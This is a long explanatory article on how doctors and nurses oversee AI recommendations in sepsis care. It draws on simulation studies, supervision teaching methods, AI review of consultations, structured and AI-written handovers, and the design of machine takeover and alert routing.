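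Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis and set hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor first chose the doses unaided and said whether they wanted a senior's help, or a second opinion if they were already senior. A recommendation then appeared on a screen, and the doctor answered the same questions again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

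The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each doctor received four safe and two unsafe recommendations, for a total of 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice. The unsafe advice called for extreme under- or overdosing, such as a large increase in the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and already high blood pressure.

| Doctor's response after seeing the recommendation | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
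|---|---|---|
| Would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Wanted senior help or a second opinion | 57% | 36% |
| Would stop it, or wanted help | 92% | – |

Doctors wanted help in 40% of trials before they saw any recommendation. That share rose after unsafe advice and fell slightly after safe advice, though the fall could be due to chance. Doctors with less than five years in intensive care asked for help in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for those with more experience. Both groups stopped roughly four in five of the unsafe recommendations. When requests for help are also counted, the less experienced doctors stopped or escalated 94% and the more experienced 91%, so the less experienced group did not let more unsafe advice through.

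Festor and colleagues also found that the doctors who moved furthest towards unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion. If that holds on real wards, juniors will often have doubts about the advice that sways them, and a senior who is easy to reach could resolve those doubts in time.

### How far to trust the 92%

The doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations themselves and asked a senior doctor for help with about seven that they did not stop. No senior answered these requests. The 92% figure counts all seven as stopped, assuming that a senior would have rejected the advice each time. If seniors had rejected it in half of these cases, the total would be about 88%, and if they had always agreed with the junior, it would be 83%.

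A senior could also do harm. The percentages imply that in around 36 trials the doctor both stopped the unsafe advice and wanted another opinion. A senior who trusted the software might have talked some of these doctors out of a correct decision. The study offers a small warning of this kind. In one of each doctor's two unsafe scenarios, the researcher playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the recommendation. This worked on two of the 38 doctors, or 5%. Both were juniors, and both switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it. (The abstract describes this as persuading doctors to change the dose, but the results concern the decision to stop or accept.)

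No doctor switched from accepting unsafe advice to stopping it, but few could have, because most had already decided to stop it. The 5% therefore does not estimate how often a nurse who has spotted an error can correct a doctor.

The study's conditions also made it easier for the doctors to stop unsafe recommendations. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme definition of "unsafe" may have inflated the share of recommendations that doctors stopped. A wildly wrong dose attracts more attention than "low risk of sepsis". The doctors had also committed to their own dose before they saw the software's, nobody hurried them, and the researchers had told them that the tool had never been tested on new patients. The junior doctor in the night case, by contrast, had other patients waiting and looked at the score first.

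Caution also led doctors to stop 29% of the safe recommendations, or about 44. Some of these refusals were probably reasonable, since nobody knows the ideal dose for a given patient with sepsis, and doctors who saw identical information chose very different doses. Requests for help would also add to seniors' workload. Doctors made about 55 requests after safe advice and 43 after unsafe advice, and a third of the recommendations were unsafe.

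In practice, unsafe advice would presumably be much rarer. If 5% of recommendations were unsafe and doctors responded as they did in the simulation, seniors would receive about 370 requests for help for every 1,000 recommendations. Only about 29 would concern unsafe advice. Doctors would make many of the 370 requests even without the AI, because they often wanted help before seeing its output. Still, the senior would be in much the same position as the second inspector in Cymek and Manzey's experiment, who checked the work of an almost error-free colleague less and less often.

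Eye-tracking glasses recorded where half of the doctors looked. These doctors glanced at the AI screen 37% more often when its recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe. But they did not look more at the software's explanations or go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient to find out what was wrong. A junior may therefore come to the senior thinking that a number looks odd but unable to say why. The senior then has to send the junior back to the evidence.

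### A conversation about the junior's reasoning

In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) describe how a senior clinician might conduct such a conversation. Besides deskilling, they worry about "never-skilling", in which trainees fail to acquire a skill, and "mis-skilling", in which trainees learn the software's mistakes. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model.

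Their method, DEFT-AI, extends an older teaching framework whose initials stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching. According to *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, it also draws on the Socratic method of teaching through questions. The occasion for it is any moment when a tool gives a judgement whose origin the user cannot trace and so has to take on trust. The score in the night case is an example. Suppose the junior had phoned the senior at 2 a.m. before prescribing anything. The conversation might have gone as follows:

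1. **Diagnosis and discussion.** The senior asks what the junior thinks is causing the fever, before either of them mentions the score. The senior then asks which tools the junior used and why. The junior has to admit that they have not found a cause and that "low risk" came from the software.
2. **Evidence.** The senior asks what supports the score and what contradicts it. To answer, the junior opens the chart and finds the breathing rate and the nurse's note about confusion. The senior may also ask how often the score misses sepsis.
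3. **Feedback.** They discuss what the junior did well and what to do differently. Calling was right, but next time the junior should read the nurse's note before the score.
4. **Teaching.** The senior draws out a general rule, such as that a low score does not rule out sepsis in a newly confused patient who is breathing fast.
5. **AI recommendation.** Here the phrase means advice to the junior about using AI. The senior might suggest letting a high score prompt extra tests but never letting a low score replace an examination.

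Diagnosis and evidence could change this patient's treatment. The remaining steps protect future patients, so they can wait until the antibiotics are running.

Asking for the junior's own view at the start makes it harder to pass off a score as a clinical judgement, but it does not produce an independent judgement, because a junior who has already seen "low risk" may have built their reasoning around it. The protection for the patient comes from the request for contrary evidence. That request would have been useful to many of the doctors in the Imperial simulation, who noticed strange advice but did not look back at the chart.

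The method also requires the junior to disclose that they used AI, because a senior cannot ask about advice that nobody has mentioned. In the teaching slides *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, Hill warns that if senior doctors do not demonstrate AI use openly, residents will use it badly and in private. Asking every junior the same neutral question, "What did you use to work this out?", might make disclosure feel less like admitting a fault.

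Several educators have taken up DEFT-AI. Hill presents it as something doctors can use on their next ward round, and UCSF introduces it in a teaching resource, *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*. *From authoring to editing* uses its three risks to propose a curriculum for trainees who check clinical notes drafted by AI. These teaching materials and proposals do not establish that seniors who follow the five steps catch more wrong recommendations than seniors who supervise as usual. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the advice juniors receive, then having some juniors present their cases to seniors who use DEFT-AI and others to seniors who do not.

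### Seniors who know the tools less well

Senior doctors may understand AI software less well than the people they supervise, which is one objection to relying on them. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) observe in *Deskilling dilemma*, an opinion article, that trainees often know more about technology than the faculty who teach them. Hospitals may then expect senior doctors to supervise the use of tools they have not mastered.

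How much a supervisor needs to know about AI depends on the kind of error. In the night case, the senior doctor needs to know that confusion and fast breathing can be signs of sepsis, which senior doctors know without any training in AI. The Imperial simulation slightly supports this view. About a fifth of the doctors had some experience of AI research, and Festor and colleagues found no sign that it affected the main outcomes, but with only about eight such doctors, they could have missed a considerable effect.

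Other errors are hard to recognise without knowing the tool. Suppose a junior asks a language model whether a patient's fever "could be a urine infection" without mentioning that the patient is confused. The model may give a sensible answer to that question that is useless for the patient. A senior who has never used such a model may not think to ask what the junior typed. An AI tool that reads scans but detects only certain abnormalities may find nothing on a scan that is far from normal, and someone who does not know which abnormalities it detects cannot interpret that result correctly.

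The junior doctor can explain what the tool does and exactly what they asked it, while the senior checks the answer against the patient. According to Medical Brief's summary, the DEFT-AI review advises educators to be open about still learning to use AI and to work through the uncertainty with their trainees. That seems better than pretending to be experts. But if neither doctor knows how often the score misses sepsis, they can't find out by discussing it, so the hospital has to give them the figure.

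### Supervising a person and supervising a machine

According to an interview on ReachMD, Abdulnour has compared AI in high-stakes care to a very good resident, who is useful and knowledgeable but still needs supervision. The comparison is a sensible warning against leaving the software unchecked, but it can mislead people about what checking involves.

Morgan and colleagues observed that questioning uncovers a colleague's mistakes more readily than a machine's. When a clinician asks a language model to explain a suggestion, the model generates new text that may not describe how it arrived at that suggestion. Juniors often hesitate or ask for help when a case feels beyond their ability, whereas software can give a wrong answer with high confidence. A junior who has missed one case of sepsis is also likely to look harder for the next, but correcting a single output on the ward usually does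 not change the software.

A hospital can run the same version of an AI tool on thousands of past cases and count its errors, which it cannot do with a junior doctor. Supervisors therefore oversee the tool mainly through records of its performance across many patients, and the doctor mainly by discussing individual decisions. A senior on the ward has to consider both the tool's score and the junior's reasoning, because the junior may have reasoned badly from an accurate score or reasonably from an inaccurate one.

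Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, studied the organisational side of supervising machines. Between 2019 and 2021 he held 40 interviews with 35 people involved with AI in English healthcare. Seventeen worked in regulation or national governance, seven for technology companies and nine for healthcare organisations, including six clinicians. The other two were a human factors specialist and a patient representative.

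One of the risks he identified is "supervisory degradation", in which an organisation expects people to oversee an automated system but does not make adequate arrangements for them to do it well. A hospital would be at fault if it relied on doctors as a safeguard, telling them to check every sepsis score, but gave them no training, no figures on the score's accuracy and no way to record that a score was wrong.

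Macrae calls the remedy "supervisory support". His interviewees wanted basic training, which one clinician compared to learning to read an X-ray. They also wanted clinicians to be able to override an output or add information that the system lacked. One expert pointed out that supervising a system is different work from using a device, and some interviewees thought hospitals might therefore have to rethink clinical roles. One suggestion was an "AI nurse" who would supervise these systems.

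These interviews predate the spread of chatbots based on large language models, and they record what informed people worried about, not how often it happened. But they show that stopping a recommendation on a real ward may require a working override, someone to report the problem to and enough time to use the override and make the report. The simulation could not show this because a doctor in the mock ward could stop a recommendation simply by saying so.

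### Reviewing an AI system's consultations afterwards

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at Google gave an AI system the role of the junior clinician who first speaks to the patient. Their version of AMIE, the company's medical chatbot, asks patients about their symptoms but must not give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. Another AI component checks each message for such advice before it reaches the patient. The system then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. Later, a doctor reads everything, including the full transcript, edits whatever needs changing, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

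In the experiment, actors played patients in 60 written scenarios. Each scenario went to the AI system, to a primary care doctor early in their independent career, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a doctor's supervision). The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as the AI. Twenty experienced primary care doctors reviewed the notes without knowing whether a person or the AI had conducted the consultation. Other doctors then rated the results.

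| Who questioned the patient | Gave no individual advice | Correct condition ranked first | Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | Edits improved the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 90.0% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 91.7% | 63.3% | 93.3% | 16.7% |
| Early-career doctors | 71.7% | 53.3% | 80.0% | 20.0% |

The AI system's diagnoses were more accurate than those of either group of clinicians. The reviewers rarely improved them, and in 21.7% of scenarios their edits made them worse. The reviewers did not know which notes came from the AI, so trust or distrust of machines cannot readily explain this. However, their check was primed, because the proposed diagnosis was already on the screen when they started. Even when the reviewers worked from the AI's notes, the raters considered their final decision appropriate in only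 half of the scenarios. When the raters found fault, it was usually because the reviewer had not edited the notes properly.

The study by Vedadi and colleagues shows a weakness of reviewing after the event. The scenarios listed warning symptoms that a careful clinician should ask about, and the AI system covered only 64.2% of them, though this was more than either group of clinicians covered. A reviewer who reads the transcript can notice that a question is missing, but only the patient can answer it. Reviewers have the option of a follow-up consultation for this purpose, but they must notice the gap before they can use it. The study did not measure what share of wrong recommendations reviewers catch, because the researchers did not plant errors in the AI's notes.

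Reviewing took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so this comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment. The AI's notes took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' notes, probably because they were wordier. A hospital that adopted such a system to save time would also have a reason to press reviewers to work faster, and the study does not establish how fast they could go before they began approving notes without reading them properly.

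The results may make the AI look better than it is. Vedadi and colleagues say that their set-up does not reproduce normal practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do. Few doctors are used to questioning patients by text without giving any opinion. The system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, so a current system would probably make different mistakes.

A more radical objection is that doctors should stop reviewing AI once it is good enough. Medical Economics reports on a perspective published in *JAMA* in August 2026, which predicts that by 2030 AI alone will outperform both physicians and physicians working with AI. From then on, according to the perspective, having physicians check the AI's work would make results worse. The reviewers who worsened more of the AI's diagnoses than they improved look like an early example of this.

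But those reviewers had only the transcript and the notes the AI had written from it. With no new information, a doctor who is less accurate than the software tends to make its answers worse. A senior on a ward can see the patient, repeat the examination and talk to the nurse. In the night case, the confusion that should have changed the diagnosis was in the nurse's note, and a score computed from temperature, pulse and blood results might not have included it. If somebody had passed that information on, a supervisor could have improved on a system that was more accurate on average.

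## Handover between shifts and departments

When the junior doctor in the night case goes home at 8 a.m., the day team takes over responsibility for a patient they know about mostly from what the junior tells them. Agha-Mir-Salim, Alberto and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Solutions to Improve Inpatient Handover in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, quote a British definition of handover as "the transfer of professional responsibility and accountability" for some or all of a patient's care. The day doctor therefore becomes accountable, often before meeting the patient, for a decision that someone else made.

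Handovers happen when a shift ends or when a patient moves to a different kind of care, for example from an emergency department to a ward. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a continuing review of patient safety practices, treats the two separately, partly because a move between departments brings in an entirely new team. According to *For Residents, by Residents*, an article on a handover tool for doctors in training, a patient can be handed over 15 times in a five-day stay.

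At each handover between shifts or departments, the incoming doctor may notice that a wrong AI recommendation does not fit the patient, since they had no part in accepting it. But they may also treat the recommendation as settled because a colleague has already acted on it.

### How a provisional label hardens

Diagnostic momentum is the tendency of a diagnosis to gain acceptance as it passes from one team to the next, even though nobody has added any evidence. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* (Kshatri, 2026) describes how this happens when patients are admitted through an emergency department, where doctors have to name a likely diagnosis and start treatment while results are still pending. The provisional diagnosis becomes harmful when the next team hears it without the doubt attached. That team may then miss a heart attack labelled "gastritis" or a blood clot in the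 lungs labelled "anxiety".

An AI recommendation can harden in the same way. In the night case it might take four steps:

1. At 2 a.m. the software displays "low risk of sepsis".
2. The junior doctor copies "low risk of sepsis" into the notes without mentioning the score.
3. At 8 a.m. the junior tells the day doctor that sepsis is unlikely.
4. The day doctor writes "fever, not septic" on the ward list.

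Each person has only shortened the statement a little, but anyone who reads the ward list will assume that a doctor considered sepsis and ruled it out. At the second step, the statement lost its provenance, the record of whether it came from a person's examination, a test or an AI system. Without that record, the day doctor cannot tell that nobody has yet examined the patient for sepsis and that doing so would be the most useful response.

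The evidence for diagnostic momentum is mostly illustrative. Kshatri devised the examples in his narrative review himself. In *Cognitive Errors and Risks Associated with Provider Handoffs*, Frye, Adewale and colleagues (2018) argue from a single emergency patient with a "migraine headache". Such accounts make the mechanism believable but don't show how often it occurs, and they concern labels chosen by doctors rather than by software.

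Poor written handovers are a related problem. *For Residents, by Residents* cites earlier research in which four out of five handover sheets contained at least one error, most commonly a missing medicine. In another study it cites, half of the documents were inaccurate or out of date within six hours of an average night shift, mainly because doctors had changed the patients' medicines. The sepsis score in the night case is also six hours old by 8 a.m., so the handover should state its age as well as its source.

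### Evidence that fresh eyes help

Handovers can lose information, but they may also help staff notice what others have missed. *When More May Be Better* reports that among newborns with gastroschisis, a condition in which the intestines protrude through a hole in the abdominal wall, those with more handovers had shorter hospital stays, even after the researchers adjusted for the severity of the condition. The researchers suggest that staff use handovers to think again about a patient, and so catch missed information.

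In a 2013 study of adults in intensive care, the odds of death fell by 23% for each additional night of cross-coverage during the first week. Cross-coverage means that a doctor from outside the patient's usual team takes over for the night. One review likened this to getting a second opinion every night.

Neither result shows that incoming doctors caught the errors. The researchers observed how often patients changed hands rather than assigning it, so units with more handovers may also differ in staffing or in the patients they take. In intensive care, a patient who dies on the second night cannot accumulate more nights of cover, which alone could produce some of the association. A direct test would compare how many wrong diagnoses incoming doctors overturned with how many correct ones they abandoned.

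The time of day probably matters too. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* points out that a night doctor is responsible for more patients, most of them unfamiliar, and has less senior supervision. That doctor comes to the case fresh but has little time to reassess it. The morning handover is a better opportunity for reassessment, provided that the day doctor forms a judgement from the patient and not only from the colleague's account.

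### The five parts of I-PASS

In a structured handover, the outgoing clinician goes through a set list of items in a fixed order, in speech, in writing or both. The best-studied version is I-PASS, named after the initials of its five parts. The descriptions in the table follow AHRQ's *Tool*, a short guide to using I-PASS, and the last column applies them to the night case.

| Part | What happens | Chance to catch the false "low" |
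|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | The sender rates the patient as stable, unstable or a "watcher", who might get worse | An unexplained fever could make the patient a watcher despite the score |
| Patient summary | The sender covers the events so far, the treatment and the current assessment | The new confusion belongs here, if the sender knows about it |
| Action list | The sender lists tasks, with a deadline and a responsible person for each | The day doctor could agree to re-examine the patient by 8.30 |
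| Situation awareness and contingency planning | The sender explains what might happen and how to respond | "If the breathing gets faster, test for sepsis" |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver sums up, asks questions and restates the main tasks | The day doctor can ask who judged the risk to be low |

The last part, in which the receiver restates the case in their own words, most resembles a check, because an account with a gap in it is harder to retell than to hear. But a receiver can also repeat "low risk of sepsis, nothing to do" perfectly, which confirms only that they received the message.

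### What the I-PASS studies measured

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, then measured them again for six months at the same time of year. The programme combined the five-part structure with a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play and a computer module for doctors in training. Senior doctors observed their handovers and gave feedback, and a poster campaign promoted the change.

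A research nurse at each hospital looked for errors in patients' records, incident reports and reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it happened before or after the change.

| Outcome per 100 admissions | Before (5,516 admissions) | After (5,224 admissions) |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
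| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23% overall and preventable harm by 30%, while a spoken handover still took about two and a half minutes per patient. Diagnostic errors fell by more than a third, which is encouraging for anyone worried about missed sepsis. Medication errors, about half of the total, did not change significantly.

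The study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the improvement. The rate of unpreventable harm stayed steady, which is some evidence against this, because a general change in patients or record-keeping would probably have affected that rate too. Errors fell significantly at six hospitals but not at the other three, although handovers became more complete at all nine. At one hospital, errors fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions. Without it, the crude reduction across the other eight would be about 17%.

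The researchers measured medical errors in general. They did not study AI or record whether a doctor had accepted a wrong recommendation from software. I-PASS may reduce overreliance by prompting questions and plans, but these figures do not show that it does.

The researchers counted a written handover as having a to-do list if it said there was nothing to do, and as having a contingency plan if it said no problems were expected. This is sensible for a patient who is well, but it also means that a handover reading "low risk of sepsis, nothing to do, no problems expected" could satisfy both items while passing on a mistake made by the software.

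In a later and larger study, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) tested whether the programme works elsewhere. They introduced it at 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals, mostly in adult and children's medicine. Observers found that both people usually or always covered all five parts in 20% of spoken handover sessions before the change and 66% afterwards. Doctors in training reported 47% fewer cases of harm from poor handovers, with major harm falling from 1.7 to 0.9 cases per doctor per year and minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3.

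These reports are weaker evidence than the chart reviews in the nine-hospital study, because the doctors who reported the harm had also taken part in the training and may have expected it to work. The hospitals had applied to join, so they were probably keener than most. Several of the researchers hold equity in a company that trains hospitals in I-PASS. They state, however, that they designed the study before the company existed and that statisticians not involved in the company analysed the data.

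More complete handovers do not always lead to measurably better outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues analysed 705 electronic handovers in an orthopaedic programme for *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (2022). Eight of nine handover elements were still better 18 months after the intervention, but they found no significant difference in readmissions or in complications such as urinary tract infections. Studies of uncommon complications need many patients, so this one could have missed a real benefit.

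AHRQ's review of research from 2013 to mid-2024 on handovers within a unit found moderate-certainty evidence, mainly from teaching hospitals, that I-PASS improves patient outcomes. It found low-certainty evidence for SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), a simpler structure. Hospitals therefore have good reason to adopt I-PASS for general safety, regardless of its effect on errors that begin with AI.

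A fixed structure can also lead staff to leave things out. The magazine ICU Management & Practice (2016) summarised an analysis of handover protocols that identified 34 negative effects, 12 of which were errors from missing information. The researchers noted that staff sometimes pass on only what the protocol requires. If a template has no place for the source of a risk rating, clinicians who follow it may never mention that the rating came from software.

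### The night case with and without a source

The following two versions of the 8 a.m. handover are invented. In the first, the junior doctor says, "Fever overnight, low risk of sepsis. Had something for it, comfortable now. Nothing to do." The day doctor has 20 patients to see and no reason to see this patient first.

In the second version, the junior says, "The patient has had a fever since 2 a.m. and we don't know the cause, so I've classed them as a watcher. The computer's sepsis score was low at 2 a.m. and I relied on it. I checked temperature and blood pressure. I didn't read the nursing notes, count the breathing rate or send blood tests. If there is new confusion, fast breathing or any drop in blood pressure, we look for sepsis again, whatever the score is."

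The second version adds four pieces of information: where the rating came from and when, what the junior checked at the bedside, what the junior did not check, and which findings should reopen the question. The day doctor now has a reason to read the nursing notes, which record the confusion, and to count the patient's breaths. Either finding is one that the junior said should reopen the question.

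The junior still does not know that the score was wrong. Someone who doubted the score would presumably have acted on that doubt during the night, so a safeguard that relied on such doubts would miss most cases of overreliance. This handover only requires the junior to report honestly what they did. Preparing it might even prompt them to count the breathing rate before going home.

In the experiment that Sánchez describes, it made little difference which source was named for the wrong advice, so naming the software may not make the day doctor much more sceptical. The list of unchecked findings is probably more useful, because the day doctor then knows what to do next.

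The longer version takes about 50 more words, or 20 seconds. The spoken handovers recorded in the nine-hospital study covered about 11 patients each, so using it for every patient would add nearly four minutes to a 27-minute session. Staff would soon shorten it to a formula such as "AI score low, reviewed", without specifying what anyone had reviewed. It makes more sense to reserve the longer version for recommendations that changed a decision, especially a decision to do nothing.

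Kshatri proposes similar wording for diagnoses made by people. Instead of "viral fever", the emergency doctor would say the fever is probably viral but warning signs and pending blood results still need review. He also wants the handover to state who will act on each pending result. His framework for practice is untested. A trial could randomise teams to use a source statement or their usual handover, plant errors in the software's advice, and count how many wrong and correct recommendations the incoming doctors reverse.

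Such a test would be more urgent if hospitals put more AI output into handovers. *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs*, a qualitative study of nursing around surgery, proposes adding predictions of likely complications to nurses' handover sheets. A prediction could alert a nurse to a danger the sender forgot to mention, but a reassuring one could spread like the false "low".

### Handovers written by AI

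Software can also write the handover, either from the patient's record or from a recording of the conversation. Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of technology for hospital handovers published between 2010 and the start of 2024. Most concerned simple tools such as electronic checklists, and none reported a successful clinical implementation of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Nurse Handover*, an editorial by Singh, Ahmed and Nashwan (2026), still describes most applications as ideas or pilots, and warns that nurses who accept AI summaries without checking them may lose track of their patients' condition.

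Jalilian, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, examined errors in AI-generated handover notes at the University of California, Los Angeles. Their assistant, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, sorted what was said in simulated handovers from the operating room to intensive care into a 38-item checklist, then listed the items that nobody had discussed. For the error analysis, two clinician educators read out five prepared scenarios and compared the notes with what they had said. The notes averaged 3.6 errors each. Wrong output was the most common type, ahead of omissions, additions and misplaced text.

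Five scripted scenarios are too few to estimate an error rate for hospitals, and the average does not distinguish trivial errors from dangerous ones. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes. Still, the assistant's design shows two ways a tidy note can hide a problem.

The assistant had instructions to keep the most recent statement when the speakers contradicted each other. That works when someone corrects a dose. But if a nurse said that a patient was newly confused and a doctor then said the patient was fine, the note could record only "fine" and omit the disagreement, which is the best clue that something needs another look.

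The assistant also flagged an item as missed only if its field was empty or marked as not available. If the model filled the field with something nobody had said, no warning would appear, and the reader would see a complete checklist even though the item had been missed.

Someone therefore has to review the note, and the outgoing and incoming clinicians can check different things. The outgoing clinician knows what happened during the shift and can notice that the confusion is missing. The incoming clinician doesn't know what was left out, but can compare the note with the patient and the original record. Singh and colleagues recommend that nurses verify AI-generated summaries, but on a busy ward each clinician may leave that to the other.

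AI summaries also remove a partial safeguard. Without them, the outgoing doctor typically speaks from memory and the incoming doctor reads the chart, so comparing the two accounts may reveal a mistake in either. If both doctors read the same summary, an error in it, such as a false "low" at the top, would mislead them both.

AI summaries could be more complete than doctors' own and still lead to more missed findings. In a made-up example, tired doctors leave out an important finding in 10 of 100 handovers, and their colleagues discover half of these by reading the nursing notes, so five are missed. AI summaries leave out a finding in only eight of 100, and the outgoing doctors restore two. If the incoming doctors trust the summary and stop reading the nursing notes, six are missed. Researchers should therefore test the whole handover and not just the accuracy of the text.

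AI could also help in the night case. A program that searched the nursing notes might include the patient's new confusion in its summary, even though the junior doctor had never read about it. The summary could link each statement to the entry it came from and keep the software's scores apart from what people observed. The incoming doctor could then see the conflict between "Confused since 1.50 a.m., nurse's note" and "sepsis score low, calculated 2 a.m." on adjacent lines.

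### When a machine hands over to a clinician

A doctor who uses a sepsis score stays in charge of the patient throughout. Some systems control part of the treatment themselves, so a clinician may have to take over from them, which is a different kind of handover from one between staff.

*1.2.1 Considering human-machine interaction*, University of York guidance on AI in healthcare, describes a hypothetical intensive care pump that adjusts a patient's insulin without waiting for instructions. When the patient's blood sugar stops responding as it should, the pump predicts that it will lose control of it. It posts an alert on the electronic record, sounds an alarm and prompts the nurse to take over. The nurse can then see the reason for the alert, how much insulin the pump has given and what it predicts will happen next.

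Under the guidance, designers should decide when the system hands over, to whom, what information it passes on and how. The timing is a compromise. If a pump alerts nurses at the first small deviation, many alerts will be needless and nurses will learn to expect false alarms. If it waits until a problem is certain, the nurse may have only a few minutes to understand something that has been developing for hours.

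When an insulin pump fails, the nurse also needs to know whether it has already increased the dose. An alarm alone does not show this, and a nurse who gives extra insulin on top of the higher dose could push the patient's blood sugar dangerously low. The review *Artificial intelligence systems for complex decision-making in acute care medicine* similarly argues that when a patient does not recover, a clinician using a diagnostic system must know which data its decision was based on and which part of the decision might be wrong.

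A system can also signal uncertainty before it hands over control. In another of the York examples, the pump calculates with 70% confidence that the patient needs a different insulin scale. It makes the change and displays an "uncertainty marker". The marker shows the nurse where to look, but the nurse is reviewing a decision the pump has already carried out.

All of this depends on the machine detecting when it cannot manage a situation. In one example from the York guidance, a patient with sepsis needs tighter control of blood sugar than usual, but the pump does not detect this, even though it has managed such patients before. No alarm sounds because the pump's data show nothing wrong. This could lead to an omission error, which a better handover message cannot prevent because the pump never sends one. In the example, a clinician trained in the pump's possible failures spots the discrepancy.

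A companion guide, the University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation*, asks hospitals to decide whether the AI system monitors itself or another part of the care system monitors it independently. Independent monitoring is the safer choice when a patient's need in sepsis goes unnoticed. A nurse who regularly checks the patient's blood sugar against a target set by a doctor for that patient could find the problem even if the pump's own assessment were normal.

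The same guide warns that clinicians who no longer make the routine adjustments may have lost track of the patient's condition when a failure requires them to act. It recommends defining the limits of the machine's authority, writing procedures for monitoring and takeover, and rehearsing those procedures in simulation and on the ward. It also recommends that hospitals review takeovers that led to harm or nearly did. The guide offers recommendations for safe design and uses the pump as an illustration, so it does not show how reliably real nurses would take over in time.

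Information also has to pass from clinicians to the pump. If a doctor gives a steroid, which raises blood sugar, and nobody records it, the pump will respond to the rise without data on its cause. Clinicians often act first and write things down later. In one York example, a doctor authorises insulin verbally because the patient needs it promptly. The pump normally requires an electronic order, but it lets the nurse override this and then reminds the doctor to complete the order. The patient gets treatment without delay, and whoever takes over next can see who made the decision.

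## Who receives the algorithm's output and who must act on it

A hospital that installs a warning system has to decide who sees its recommendations and in what order, what other information appears with them, and who must reply. The same risk score can appear on every doctor's screen, go only to one nurse's tablet, or stay hidden until someone has compared it with the patient's record.

### Four choices about every warning

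When more people see a score, more of them can object to it, but they also all start from the same score. Sending it to one person keeps it from influencing everyone else's judgement, but that person must be able to act on it. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of warning tools, describes a randomised trial from 2013 in which a US hospital sent alerts about ward patients to the nurse manager. Patients whose alerts reached the manager were as likely to die or move to intensive care as those in the control group.

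The order in which staff receive an alert matters because the first recipient influences everyone who hears about the patient afterwards. A nurse who reads the chart before phoning a doctor can stop a false alarm or add facts the software lacks, but can also stop a correct alert. If the nurse does call, the doctor may check less carefully because someone has already screened the case.

A recipient who sees only a score must either trust it or look everything up. Showing the breathing rate and the latest nursing note beside the score makes any conflict between them easier to see. But a screen that lists only the measurements that raised the score gives the reader no reason to doubt it.

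An alert may go unanswered if nobody has to reply. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a one-year trial in which software flagged ward patients and staff could choose whether to review their treatment. Of 2,906 admissions with an alert, staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 (48.4%). Cardiac arrests were about half as common in this group as in the rest (1.06% compared with 2.07%), but staff chose whom to reassess or treat, so other differences between the patients could explain the gap. Some of the unanswered alerts may have been false alarms that a doctor sensibly dismissed. A compulsory reply would distinguish those from alerts that nobody read. Staff could still tick a box without looking at the patient, but a reply that requires a new measurement is harder to fake.

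Four hospital systems have made these choices differently. Three involve a rapid response team (experienced staff who come to patients who are getting worse) or compete with one for the same task.

| System | First to see the score or alert | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch, Duke | A rapid response nurse with a tablet | The nurse reads the record and phones the emergency doctor |
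| Advance Alert Monitor, Kaiser Permanente | A nurse working remotely | The remote nurse reads the record, then a rapid response nurse assesses the patient and calls the doctor |
| Deterioration alert, Stanford | The patient's nurse and doctor together | They meet and work through a checklist |
| CONCERN, two US health systems | The whole care team | Nurses and doctors can discuss the same score |

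A patient with a broken leg may have a fast pulse and fast breathing because of pain, and the software may rate that patient as high risk. A doctor who gives antibiotics and intravenous fluid because of that rating, without considering the leg, makes a commission error.

### Sepsis Watch and the nurse's phone call

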